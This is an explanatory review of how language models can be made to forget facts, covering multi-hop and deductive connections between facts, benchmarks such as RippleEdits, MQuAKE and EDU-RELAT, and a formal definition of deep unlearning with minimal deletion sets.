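# Multi-hop and logical consistency as a requirement for forgetting facts in language models

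## What does it mean to forget a fact that is tied to other facts?

A large language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it picks up facts about people, places and events. Unlearning means changing the model after training so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, designated knowledge or the influence of designated data. Most methods target facts one by one, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. But facts are connected. Someone who knows who a woman's husband is, and who his child is, can make a good guess about who her child is. Researchers disagree about whether a request to forget one fact also covers the facts around it, and whether a model counts as a success can depend on the answer.

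### Why people want facts removed

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) gave an early list of reasons for unlearning: harmful answers, copyrighted text, false statements, changing content policies, and users who withdraw consent to the use of their data. European data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, though lawyers still disagree about how far that right applies to trained models.

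Some people object to what a model says, regardless of which documents it learned from. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT invented the murders, though the name and some of the surrounding details were real. Holmen's complaint went to Norway's data regulator in March 2025, and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it. Deleting a training document would be an odd remedy for a story the chatbot made up.

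Even when a fact does come from a document, deleting it from a trained model is hard. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer cannot find and delete one piece of information among a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to take it out of the training data and train a new model. That discards all the earlier training, and for today's largest models it is often prohibitively expensive. Thousands of people might request deletions, and even a developer who handled many requests in one run would have to retrain repeatedly. Some techniques reduce the amount of retraining, but they usually require a particular training process from the start, so they cannot be applied to existing models trained without it. Developers therefore mostly adjust the model they have.

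### Triples, forget sets and two standard methods

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the example (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk) and counts a model as having the fact if it gives the right object when asked with the subject and relation. The forget set contains what the model must forget, and the retain set contains what it must keep. In some papers these sets contain training examples, and in others they contain facts. The difference hardly matters when each training sentence states one fact, but it matters a good deal when a fact appears in hundreds of documents that nobody has tracked down. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that facts may come from records nobody can identify.

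Gradient ascent (GA) is one of two methods that recur throughout the literature. It reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set, so the target answers become less probable instead of more probable. The quantity that GA minimises has no lower limit, so the method keeps reducing an answer's probability even when it is already close to zero, and the model soon produces gibberish.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) to slow this collapse. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where r is the target answer's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero, the loss levels off and its gradient shrinks. NPO becomes GA in the limit where β approaches zero.

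Both methods can still damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove, so researchers add ordinary training on the retain set. Choi and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, ranked the correct answer first. On retained facts, NPO alone lowered the rate from 98.9% to 14.1%, and adding training on the retain set brought it back to 94.4%. But this training also raised the rate on the facts to be forgotten, from 11.0% after NPO alone to 66.8%. Choi and colleagues had deliberately tuned the procedure to favour retention, so the 66.8% reflects that choice as well as a limit of the method.

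### Four kinds of connection in one family

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) includes an invented family that gives a small example of how one fact connects to others. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and their child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose the target fact, the one a forget request names, is (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross).

Some questions ask for the target fact in another form. "Who is Camila Flores's child?" can be translated or paraphrased, for example as "To whom did Camila Flores give birth?" The inverse relation, (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores), states the same link from the child's side. A question can also use an alias, such as Lily Potter for Lily Evans in the Harry Potter novels. Few dispute that a model should forget these forms along with the target. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, ask that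 a model that has unlearned Einstein's Nobel Prize also fail when the question says "award" instead of "prize", while still knowing that Einstein was a physicist. Success on the original wording does not guarantee success on other forms, so some tests avoid that wording altogether. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes a test that replaces a person's usual name with aliases, descriptions and clues.

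However, "Xavier Ross's wife" identifies Camila only to someone who separately knows about the marriage, so "Who is the child of Xavier Ross's wife?" is both a reworded question and a two-step one. The inverse relation is also a borderline case. Dahal and colleagues test it alongside paraphrases, whereas Wu and colleagues write it as a rule of inference, from (B, mother, A) to (A, child, B).

Next come facts that imply the target. Neither (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) nor (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) mentions mother and child together. Combined, they yield the target by a rule that Wu and colleagues write as

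(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

Each of the two is a supporting fact, and the pair forms a supporting path. The rule holds in the invented family but can fail in a real one, because Xavier may have had Wyatt with somebody else. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano still has the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites also form craters. Since supporting facts can make a target either certain or only likely, a definition of forgetting has to specify how likely a target can remain and still count as forgotten.

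Other facts follow from the target. If Wyatt is Camila's child, then Camila is a parent, and if she is married to Xavier, he is Wyatt's father or stepfather. These consequences often carry less information than the target does. For example, nobody can infer Wyatt's name from "Camila Flores is a parent." Wang and colleagues separate consequences from supporting facts by the direction of the reasoning. Researchers who study knowledge editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another, work forward from a changed premise to its effects. To stop someone from reconstructing a target, a developer has to work backward from the target to the premises that yield it.

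Finally, some questions require combining the target with another fact. Answering "What is the birthplace of Camila Flores's child?" requires the target, which links Camila to Wyatt, and a second fact, Wyatt's birthplace. This makes it a multi-hop question, whereas a single-hop question requires only one fact. Choi and colleagues build such questions from chains in which the object of one triple is the subject of the next. For example, "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" follows a chain from Tesla to Elon Musk to Pretoria. But "multi-hop" also describes questions like "Who is the child of Camila Flores's husband?", which can be answered with Wyatt's name from the supporting facts, without using the target. A score on multi-hop questions is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question it covers.

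### Two demands on a model that has forgotten

Papers on unlearning often treat two demands as one, although a model can meet either without meeting the other. The first is that nobody can deduce the target fact from what the model retains. Researchers call unlearning that meets this demand "deep". The second is that the model can no longer answer questions that depend on the target fact.

Take a model that has lost the target in all its wordings, and the marriage too. Nothing it retains links Camila to Wyatt. But suppose the training text included a magazine profile which mentioned, without giving a name, that Camila Flores's child comes from Seattle, and the model learned this as a fact in its own right. It will still give Seattle as the birthplace of Camila's child. The target is out of reach, and a question that ought to depend on it gets the right answer anyway. (If Wyatt were the only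 person from Seattle in everything the model had learned, the profile would give the target away as well.)

Suppose a model has lost the target but kept the marriage, Wyatt's father and Wyatt's birthplace. It fails to give the birthplace of Camila's child because it does not combine separate facts within one answer, and it fails every other question that depends on the target for the same reason. A user can still ask who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then deduce the target. Wu and colleagues are concerned that an adversary could extract the supporting facts and make this kind of deduction.

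Unlike the first case, the model in the second passes only because it reasons poorly. A model that drew every conclusion it could would get from the marriage to Wyatt and from Wyatt to the birthplace. If such a model had kept the birthplace and still could not answer, then it could not deduce the target. Actual models draw some conclusions and miss others, so failure on dependent questions is weak evidence that the supporting facts are gone. Success on a dependent question also does not prove that anyone can recover the target, as the magazine profile shows.

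Published tests do not always distinguish between whether a model still holds a fact and whether a user can recover it. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that fails to give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. They ask that "unlearned" knowledge stay inaccessible along many different reasoning paths, which seems to mean that a user should not be able to recover the target. Yet one of their sample questions is about the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, and the underlying fact is that he was a citizen of France. A correct answer of "Europe" suggests that the model still holds and uses that fact, but it leaves a user with dozens of countries to choose from. The result is useful as a sign that forgetting was shallow, but it overstates how much a user could learn about the target.

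### How much has to go with the fact?

Wang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* all hold that forgetting a fact must extend to the facts that support it. If anyone can rebuild the fact from what remains, the person who asked for its removal has gained very little. But it is hard to know where to stop. To keep anyone from inferring the fact about Wyatt, a developer may have to remove the fact of Camila's marriage, which is true and which no one objected to, and that fact has supporting facts of its own. Choi and colleagues, who want multi-hop questions to fail, concede that people may disagree about how many hops to remove, since removing connected facts could also remove much broader knowledge from the model.

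A second view defines unlearning by the training data. Zhang and colleagues aim for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the examples in the forget set, and they compare it with a model retrained without them. This standard does not require removing facts that a model can deduce from the remaining data. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one training sentence states that Carlos will be at Susan's house for a party this Thursday, and another states that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may deduce that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but no sentence states this, so there is none to delete. Likewise, if the documents about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father stay in the retain set, a retrained model would learn from them too, so on this view being able to infer the rest is not a failure of unlearning.

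The remaining position is that the answer depends on the purpose of forgetting. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of data from suppressing an output, and argue that the relevant law and the circumstances of use determine which is adequate. Yao and colleagues, concerned with harmful answers, want outputs as far as possible from the undesirable ones and explicitly do not aim to match a retrained model. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) want a model to stop reproducing the text of songs and books but still be able to say where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. If Camila, Xavier and Wyatt were characters in a novel whose publisher objected to copying, a model could forget only the novel's sentences and keep the whole family tree, but if Camila were a real woman hiding her child from a stalker, the model might have to forget the marriage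 as well.

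## What does knowledge editing show about changing connected facts?

Research on knowledge editing was the first to measure how a change to one fact spreads to others. If a model is edited to reflect Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, its answer about which league he plays in should also change, and probably its answer about which country he lives in. These required changes are called the edit's ripple effect, although some later papers, such as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), use the phrase for accidental damage to other facts.

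### Six checks on one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that applies six kinds of check to an edited model. In the paper's running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the checks require an answer to change, while the other two, preservation and relation specificity, require it to stay the same.

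| Check | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
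| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and cover 54 relations for which Cohen and colleagues wrote the logical rules by hand. The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recently added facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. These add up to 4,000, but the abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

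Cohen and colleagues compared three editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights in one part of the network, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a local edit. The comparison included only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on questions that used aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but logical generalization was much less reliable. With ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, logical generalization accuracy was 53.8% for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more facts that depend on the edited one.

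Cohen and colleagues got the best results with the simplest approach, which left the weights alone and put the new fact before each question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The models could evidently work out many consequences of a fact in the prompt, but often failed to when ROME had written the same fact into the weights.

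A weakness in RippleEdits inflates some of these scores. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of its test questions about propagation appear word for word in the edit. For instance, the answer to an alias question is always the new object, so a model can pass by repeating "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever Prince comes up.

### Recalling an edit and using it

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edited models on multi-hop questions. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. Each test case uses a chain of two to four Wikidata triples. A language model wrote three wordings of a question from each chain, and the edited model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. The 9,171 counterfactual cases replace one or more facts in each chain with false ones, and the 1,868 temporal cases use real-world changes.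 Most later papers use a subset of 3,000 counterfactual cases.

*MQuAKE* showed that an edited model can recall a new fact and still do poorly on multi-hop questions that depend on it. In a later test with GPT-J, *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reported that ROME's average accuracy was 26.3% on the multi-hop questions and 17.3% on those with four hops. *MQuAKE* also introduced a workaround, MeLLo, which keeps the edits as sentences in an external memory. MeLLo has the model split a question into single-hop parts and checks each part against the memory.

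### Do errors in MQuAKE undermine these results?

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the MQuAKE dataset and reported that errors affect "up to 33% or 76%" of it. Both figures depend on how an experimenter uses the data. Each case has its own edits and expected answer, but many experiments apply the edits of hundreds of cases to one model. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another's expected answer relies on his real citizenship. When an experimenter applies the edits of all 3,000 cases in the popular subset, 998 of them (33%) have an expected answer that conflicts with another case's edit. The 76% applies to the temporal part when an experimenter edits 100 cases and also scores the unedited ones, which most earlier papers did not do. Neither problem arises when an experimenter edits one case at a time and scores only that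 case.

The audit also found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one question should be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings are about Mohler's own religion. Correctly learning that he has a new employer should not change a model's answer to them.

The gap between recall and use appears in RippleEdits as well as MQuAKE. RippleEdits has its own questions and scores only edits that worked. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the three editing methods averaged between 13.6% and 39.1% on its two compositionality checks. Comparisons between methods on MQuAKE are less reliable, because errors in the original data hid much of the difference between a strong method and a weak one. Zhong and colleagues tested their own method, GWalk, which stores edited facts as a graph outside the model. With 1,000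 cases edited, GWalk's score rose from 36.1% on the original data to 57.4% on the corrected data, while MeLLo's rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%.

The MQuAKE team has released its own correction, which removes the conflicts among edited cases but not the incomplete questions. Researchers have not settled on one version. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) used the remastered data and *HyperPatch* (2026) used the team's correction, so their scores are not directly comparable.

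### What newer methods achieve

Some recent scores on MQuAKE are very high. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports 90.2% on multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its method uses questions from the rest of MQuAKE to train the model to pick the relevant edits from a list given with each question. Zhong and colleagues had raised a concern about an earlier method with the same kind of split. Because MQuAKE has only 37 relations, training on one part of it may give an advantage that would not carry over to other questions.

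*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reached 85.3% on the temporal part by training a model on both a fact's new value and how the fact changed. But Qwen2.5-7B already answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before any editing, probably because its training data included many of the "new" facts.

Editing methods still perform poorly on harder questions. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions that can have several correct answers, such as which filming locations two movies have in common. With a single edit, the best result was 47.1%, from MeLLo on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no method exceeded 19.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. MEMIT's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 28.6% with one edit to 2.0% with 3,000. Cheng and colleagues found that, on the smallest model, much of MEMIT's score came from repeating the inserted names in answer to any related question.

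RippleEdits also remains difficult for methods that change the weights. *SUIT* (2025) tested three such methods on 100 edits about popular subjects, and their logical generalization scores ranged from 19% to 26%. All three scored zero on Compositionality II, where questions refer to the edited subject through another one, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records." Two of the methods still answered every alias question correctly.

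### Who decides what else should change?

All these benchmarks need an answer key, and it is often unclear which answers belong in it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve open problems, several drawn from philosophers' work on how a rational person should revise beliefs. One is that new information can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country, and there is no agreed way to choose. Denying a fact routinely causes this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, a model would have little basis for naming another address.

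Deleting a fact provides even less information than denying it. A model that has forgotten who Camila Flores's child is should not conclude that she has no children. It has lost a reason for believing something and gained no reason for believing the opposite. (Philosophers have a separate theory for giving up a belief without replacing it.)

Which connected facts must change also depends on which facts are held fixed. *EVEDIT* (2024) attaches a "deduction anchor" to each edit, which is a set of existing facts that the editor assumes stay true. Suppose nobody should be able to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child from the facts that Camila is married to Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Logic does not determine which of the two facts to remove, but if one is in the anchor, the other must be removed.

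Many connections between facts are also only probable. Someone who learns that a new species is a vertebrate should adjust their estimate of whether it is venomous, but Hase and colleagues point out that even experts could reasonably disagree about how much. To get exact answers, they built an artificial world from Wikidata entities and trained a small, 83-million-parameter model on sentences about it. In this world, some facts made others more likely, so that where a person studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, provided the correct answer after each edit.

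Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a light form of fine-tuning. When an edit should have changed the answer to a connected question, the model learned the new fact every time but gave the correct connected answer only 1% of the time. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make that change. It also did not accept the statement that the new sentence about her education "is true". Hase and colleagues note that such a small model lacks some basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better, so the 1% is better evidence about what a test can measure than about current models.

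### Where the parallel with forgetting breaks

An editing or unlearning method can change a model's answer to a question but leave connected facts unchanged. A perfect score on that question is therefore weak evidence about the connected facts.

Editing and forgetting differ in what counts as correct. An edit supplies a new value, which has its own consequences. If Camila's child is now someone called Nora Ross, a tester can look up where Nora was born and check whether the model names that place as the birthplace of Camila's child. If a developer only deletes the link to Wyatt, there is no new birthplace to check. The model might decline to answer, or guess as someone who never knew would.

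A failed edit can look like successful forgetting. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME had edited it. The model gave the old answer to 20.5% of them, a wrong or irrelevant answer to 34.5%, and something like "unknown" to 45%. All of these count as editing errors, but when the aim is to remove a fact, the old answers are the main concern and "unknown" may be what the developer wants. Poor scores on editing benchmarks can therefore overstate how much old knowledge a model would still reveal.

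Even a benchmark that includes deletions may not test whether they worked. Some edits in *COMPKE* remove a name from a list, such as a list of a company's managers. But its two accuracy measures cover only the names that the edit added or kept, so they don't show whether the model still gives the deleted name.

The difference in direction that Wang and colleagues describe also affects the tests. RippleEdits and MQuAKE mostly check facts that follow from a changed fact, not facts that imply it. After the edit that makes Nora the child of Camila, a model could pass such a test by answering every question about Nora's birthplace and school correctly. It could still retain the fact that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, from which a user could work out the old fact. Researchers have since adapted MQuAKE's chains to test unlearning, but the chains alone do not show whether such supporting facts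 are gone.

*ThinkEval* (2025) is an editing benchmark that does work backward. It follows chains of questions that lead to the original object and records how probable the original answers are before and after the edit. It combines these probabilities into a score called indirect fact recovery, which is high when the old fact is still easy to deduce. This is much closer to what deep unlearning requires than a forward test.

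### Using editing methods to forget

A developer can use an editing method for unlearning by making the new value a refusal, such as replacing "Wyatt Ross" with "I don't know". According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers now often include editing methods as baselines in unlearning experiments.

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods with four standard unlearning methods. In one experiment, they tried to make Llama2-7B forget 40 real-world facts from its original training. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82.

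| Method | Facts to forget, original question | Facts to forget, reworded question | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GA with training on the retain set | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer a refusal) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent (GA) made the model unusable, while AlphaEdit came closest to forgetting the right facts and keeping the others. Rewording the questions recovered few of the facts AlphaEdit had removed. AlphaEdit did not have the same advantage on facts the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues taught the same model invented contracts, then had it forget some of them. AlphaEdit cut the score on the contracts to be kept from 1.00 to 0.25, while GA combined with training on the retain set left it at 0.80.

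Editing many facts with ROME or MEMIT had made the model useless, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one and attached a single refusal to the whole group. With five questions in each group and 80 facts to forget, both methods almost matched AlphaEdit. Grouping works only because the facts being deleted do not need different new answers, as they would in ordinary editing.

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that editing could make models forget better than standard unlearning methods could, but that most combinations of editing method and replacement answer fell short of the reference behaviour, and that effective forgetting reduced overall performance. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT suppress original facts without erasing them, and that a small adjustment learned from a few edits can restore other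 suppressed facts too.

Li and colleagues tested original and reworded questions, so their results don't show whether a user could still deduce the forgotten facts. AlphaEdit may not prevent this on its own, because it limits each change to the weights so that answers about preserved knowledge stay the same. A supporting fact such as Camila's marriage counts as preserved knowledge unless it is on the list of facts to forget.

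## When can a forgotten fact still be deduced?

Camila Flores's marriage helps reveal who her child is only because a rule connects the two facts. Wu and colleagues base a definition on this observation. They treat a model's knowledge as a list of triples and ask what a perfect reasoner could derive from the triples that remain after unlearning.

### A definition of deep unlearning

The knowledge base, K, is the set of facts the model has before unlearning, and R is a set of rules, each with one or more premises and a single conclusion. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains K and everything the rules derive from it in any number of steps. It can be computed by applying every rule to the facts in K, adding the conclusions to those facts, and repeating until the rules produce nothing new.

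Unlearning makes the model lose some set of facts, U. This set includes accidental losses as well as intended ones. If k is the target fact, superficial unlearning requires only that k is in U. Deep unlearning requires that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

The target must not be deducible from the facts that remain. A model that has lost all its facts meets this condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. This is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, but returning any one of them to the model makes it deducible again.

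In the invented family, K contains three facts: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), which is the target, (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) and (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross). The only rule is that a husband's child is also his wife's child. Removing the target alone fails, because the other two facts restore it. There are two minimal sets:

- the target and the marriage
- the target and Wyatt's father

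Forgetting either set of facts prevents the deduction, but Camila might strongly prefer one. If her marriage is public knowledge and who Wyatt's father is is not, she would presumably rather have the model forget who his father is.

### Recall and accuracy

Recall measures how much of a minimal set the model has lost. Since a target can have several minimal sets, Wu and colleagues compare the lost facts with each one and keep the best match:

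recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal sets U*.

Accuracy measures the damage elsewhere. It is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still has. (Both terms have other meanings in machine learning, where accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct.)

| Facts the model loses | Recall | Accuracy | Can someone deduce the target? |
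|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| The target and the marriage | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three | 1 | 0 | No |

A method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/2, because the target is half of either minimal set. Its accuracy is 1, because it keeps the one fact outside that set.

If recall is below 1, even at 0.9, at least one complete derivation of the target survives, so the target is still deducible. If it were not, we could return the lost facts to the model one at a time, leaving out only those that would make the target deducible again. The facts left out would form a minimal set, and the model would have lost all of them, so recall would be 1. High recall may still indicate that fewer derivations survive, or that the surviving ones are longer, but recall alone doesn't show this.

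Accuracy does not count the loss of supporting facts in the matching minimal set, so a method that deletes Camila's marriage along with the target gets a perfect score. Wu and colleagues report that in larger families, deep unlearning of a single fact can require removing more than ten facts. A method could therefore delete ten true facts that nobody asked it to forget and still have an accuracy of 1. Anyone who thinks a forget request covers only the target would call this over-forgetting, which accuracy does not measure.

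### How to find the minimal sets

With three facts, a reader can find the minimal sets by inspection. With hundreds of facts and dozens of rules, Wu and colleagues need a search procedure:

1. Mark the target for removal.
2. List every derivation of the target, meaning every way in which a rule produces it from facts in the deductive closure. From each derivation that contains no marked fact yet, pick one fact and mark it.
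3. Treat each newly marked fact in the same way, because the rules might restore it too. Continue until every derivation of every marked fact contains a marked fact.
4. Keep only the marked facts that the model actually had, since some may have been conclusions that appeared only in the closure.
5. Prune the set by returning any fact whose return does not make the target deducible.

The third step matters when a supporting fact can itself be deduced from another fact. Suppose the model also has (Xavier Ross, child, Wyatt Ross), and under a second rule, a man is the father of his children. If the search picks the marriage in step 2, it can stop with a minimal set of two facts, because nothing else in this small example implies the marriage. If it picks the fact about Wyatt's father instead, that fact can still be deduced from the one about Xavier's child, so the search must mark both, which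 gives a minimal set of three. A set is "minimal" if it contains no unnecessary facts, even if a smaller set exists.

Pruning is necessary because a later choice can make an earlier one pointless. Add a third rule, by which Camila's marriage and Xavier's child together imply the target directly. The search might pick Wyatt's father from one derivation and the marriage from another. It would then also mark Xavier's child, to stop anyone from deducing the father. But removing the marriage breaks both derivations of the target on its own, so pruning can return the other two facts. (If pruning happened to return the marriage first, it would have to keep the other two out, and would arrive at the set of three.)

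The procedure always produces a set that works. After step 3, every derivation of a marked fact lacks at least one premise, so no rule can restore any marked fact, including the target. Pruning then removes any unnecessary facts from the set. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set or every minimal set.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A special case shows the difficulty. Suppose that many different pairs of facts each imply the target. Draw every supporting fact as a dot, and connect two dots with a line if they imply the target together. To block every derivation, a developer has to remove at least one dot from every line. Doing this with as few dots as possible is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. (Some unlearning methods simplify the task by treating facts as links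 in a graph and looking for a minimum cut.)

Listing every minimal set can also be impractical because there can be so many. If ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target, and nothing implies the facts in those pairs, then blocking the deduction means removing one fact from each pair, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, minimal sets. Wu and colleagues therefore run the search repeatedly with different choices and collect the distinct results. For more than half of the facts in their test data, this produced between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

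Family facts produce this variety because most of them can be deduced in several ways. If Wyatt had a sister, his link to Camila might also follow from the sister's link to Camila and the fact that she and Wyatt are siblings. For each deduction, there is a choice of which fact to remove, and each removed fact may itself be deducible from others. Philosophers who study how to give up a belief also find more than one acceptable choice.

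Because the search can miss minimal sets, it can also underestimate recall. If a model has lost every fact in a minimal set that the search didn't find, it has forgotten the target deeply, but its measured recall would be below 1. So the proof about recall strictly applies only when the list of minimal sets is complete.

### Forgetting one fact about a hundred invented people

To test unlearning methods against this definition, Wu and colleagues built EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 invented people. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person) and 48 rules for deducing family relationships from one another. The families are meant to be plausible. Children usually have their father's surname, mothers are a reasonable age when their children are born, and people's jobs suit their era.

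Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on questions and answers about these facts until the models had memorised them all. The models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b (7 billion) and Llama3-8b (8 billion). The targets were 55 facts, five for each of 11 family relationships. Each run started from the fully taught model and removed only one target, so damage from separate removals did not accumulate.

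Two of the four methods were GA and NPO. The third, task vectors, trains the model further on the target until it overfits, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The fourth, "Who's Harry Potter", also trains an overfitted copy, but uses it to adjust next-word probabilities instead of the weights. It lowers the probability of words that are more likely under the copy than under the original model.

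All four methods have a setting that controls how strongly they unlearn. For GA and NPO it is the number of training steps, and for the other two it is a multiplier. A stronger setting generally raises recall and lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried several settings for each target and reported two averages: accuracy when recall was at least 0.8, and recall when accuracy was at least 0.8. These were the results for Llama3-8b:

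| Method | Accuracy when recall is at least 0.8 | Recall when accuracy is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Task vectors | 0.63 | 0.48 |

"Who's Harry Potter" did much worse, with an accuracy of 0.19 at the required recall. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the four models. GA came close on Llama2-7b, where its accuracy was 0.77 and its recall 0.75.

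With about 700 facts in the dataset, an accuracy of 0.72 means that the model lost roughly 190 facts outside the minimal set to forget one target. Even then, a recall of 0.8 does not guarantee that the target can no longer be deduced. Wu and colleagues consider even an accuracy of 0.8 a large loss for removing one fact, since a developer would usually have many to remove.

Superficial unlearning was much easier. GA could make a model stop giving the target fact without losing much accuracy. But if the minimal set has 11 facts, a method that removed only the target would have a recall of 1/11, or about 0.09, even though it would pass a conventional test.

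Unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the target. On the two Llama models, GA at the required recall kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to similarity, because the targets were also family relationships. A developer who checked only unrelated knowledge would miss much of the damage.

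GA, NPO and task vectors also did better on the two larger models, where their accuracy was often about 0.1 higher at the required recall. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so that unlearning one fact affects the right related facts. This explanation is a guess, and the four models also differ in age and training data, which the experiment did not separate from size.

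### What the methods were asked to do

Each of the four methods received only the target fact, not a minimal set. When GA raised recall above the level of superficial unlearning, it was because extra training steps on one question damaged the answers to others, some of which happened to be supporting facts. GA had no information about which relatives mattered for the deduction.

This makes the result less surprising, and somewhat narrower than the paper's main observation that no method can deeply unlearn "even for just a single fact". The experiment shows that unlearning a target fact does not automatically remove the facts that support it, and that unlearning harder is an inefficient way to remove them. It doesn't show how GA or NPO would perform if given a list of the 11 facts to remove. Wu and colleagues leave that kind of method to later research, and distinguish between developers who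 know all the rules and facts and developers who do not.

The methods also ran without ordinary training on a retain set. Adding it would probably have improved accuracy, but it is less clear that it would have improved the trade-off. The retain set would normally include the supporting facts unless someone had identified them in advance. Training the model to preserve Camila's marriage, for example, would strengthen one of the premises from which the target can be deduced.

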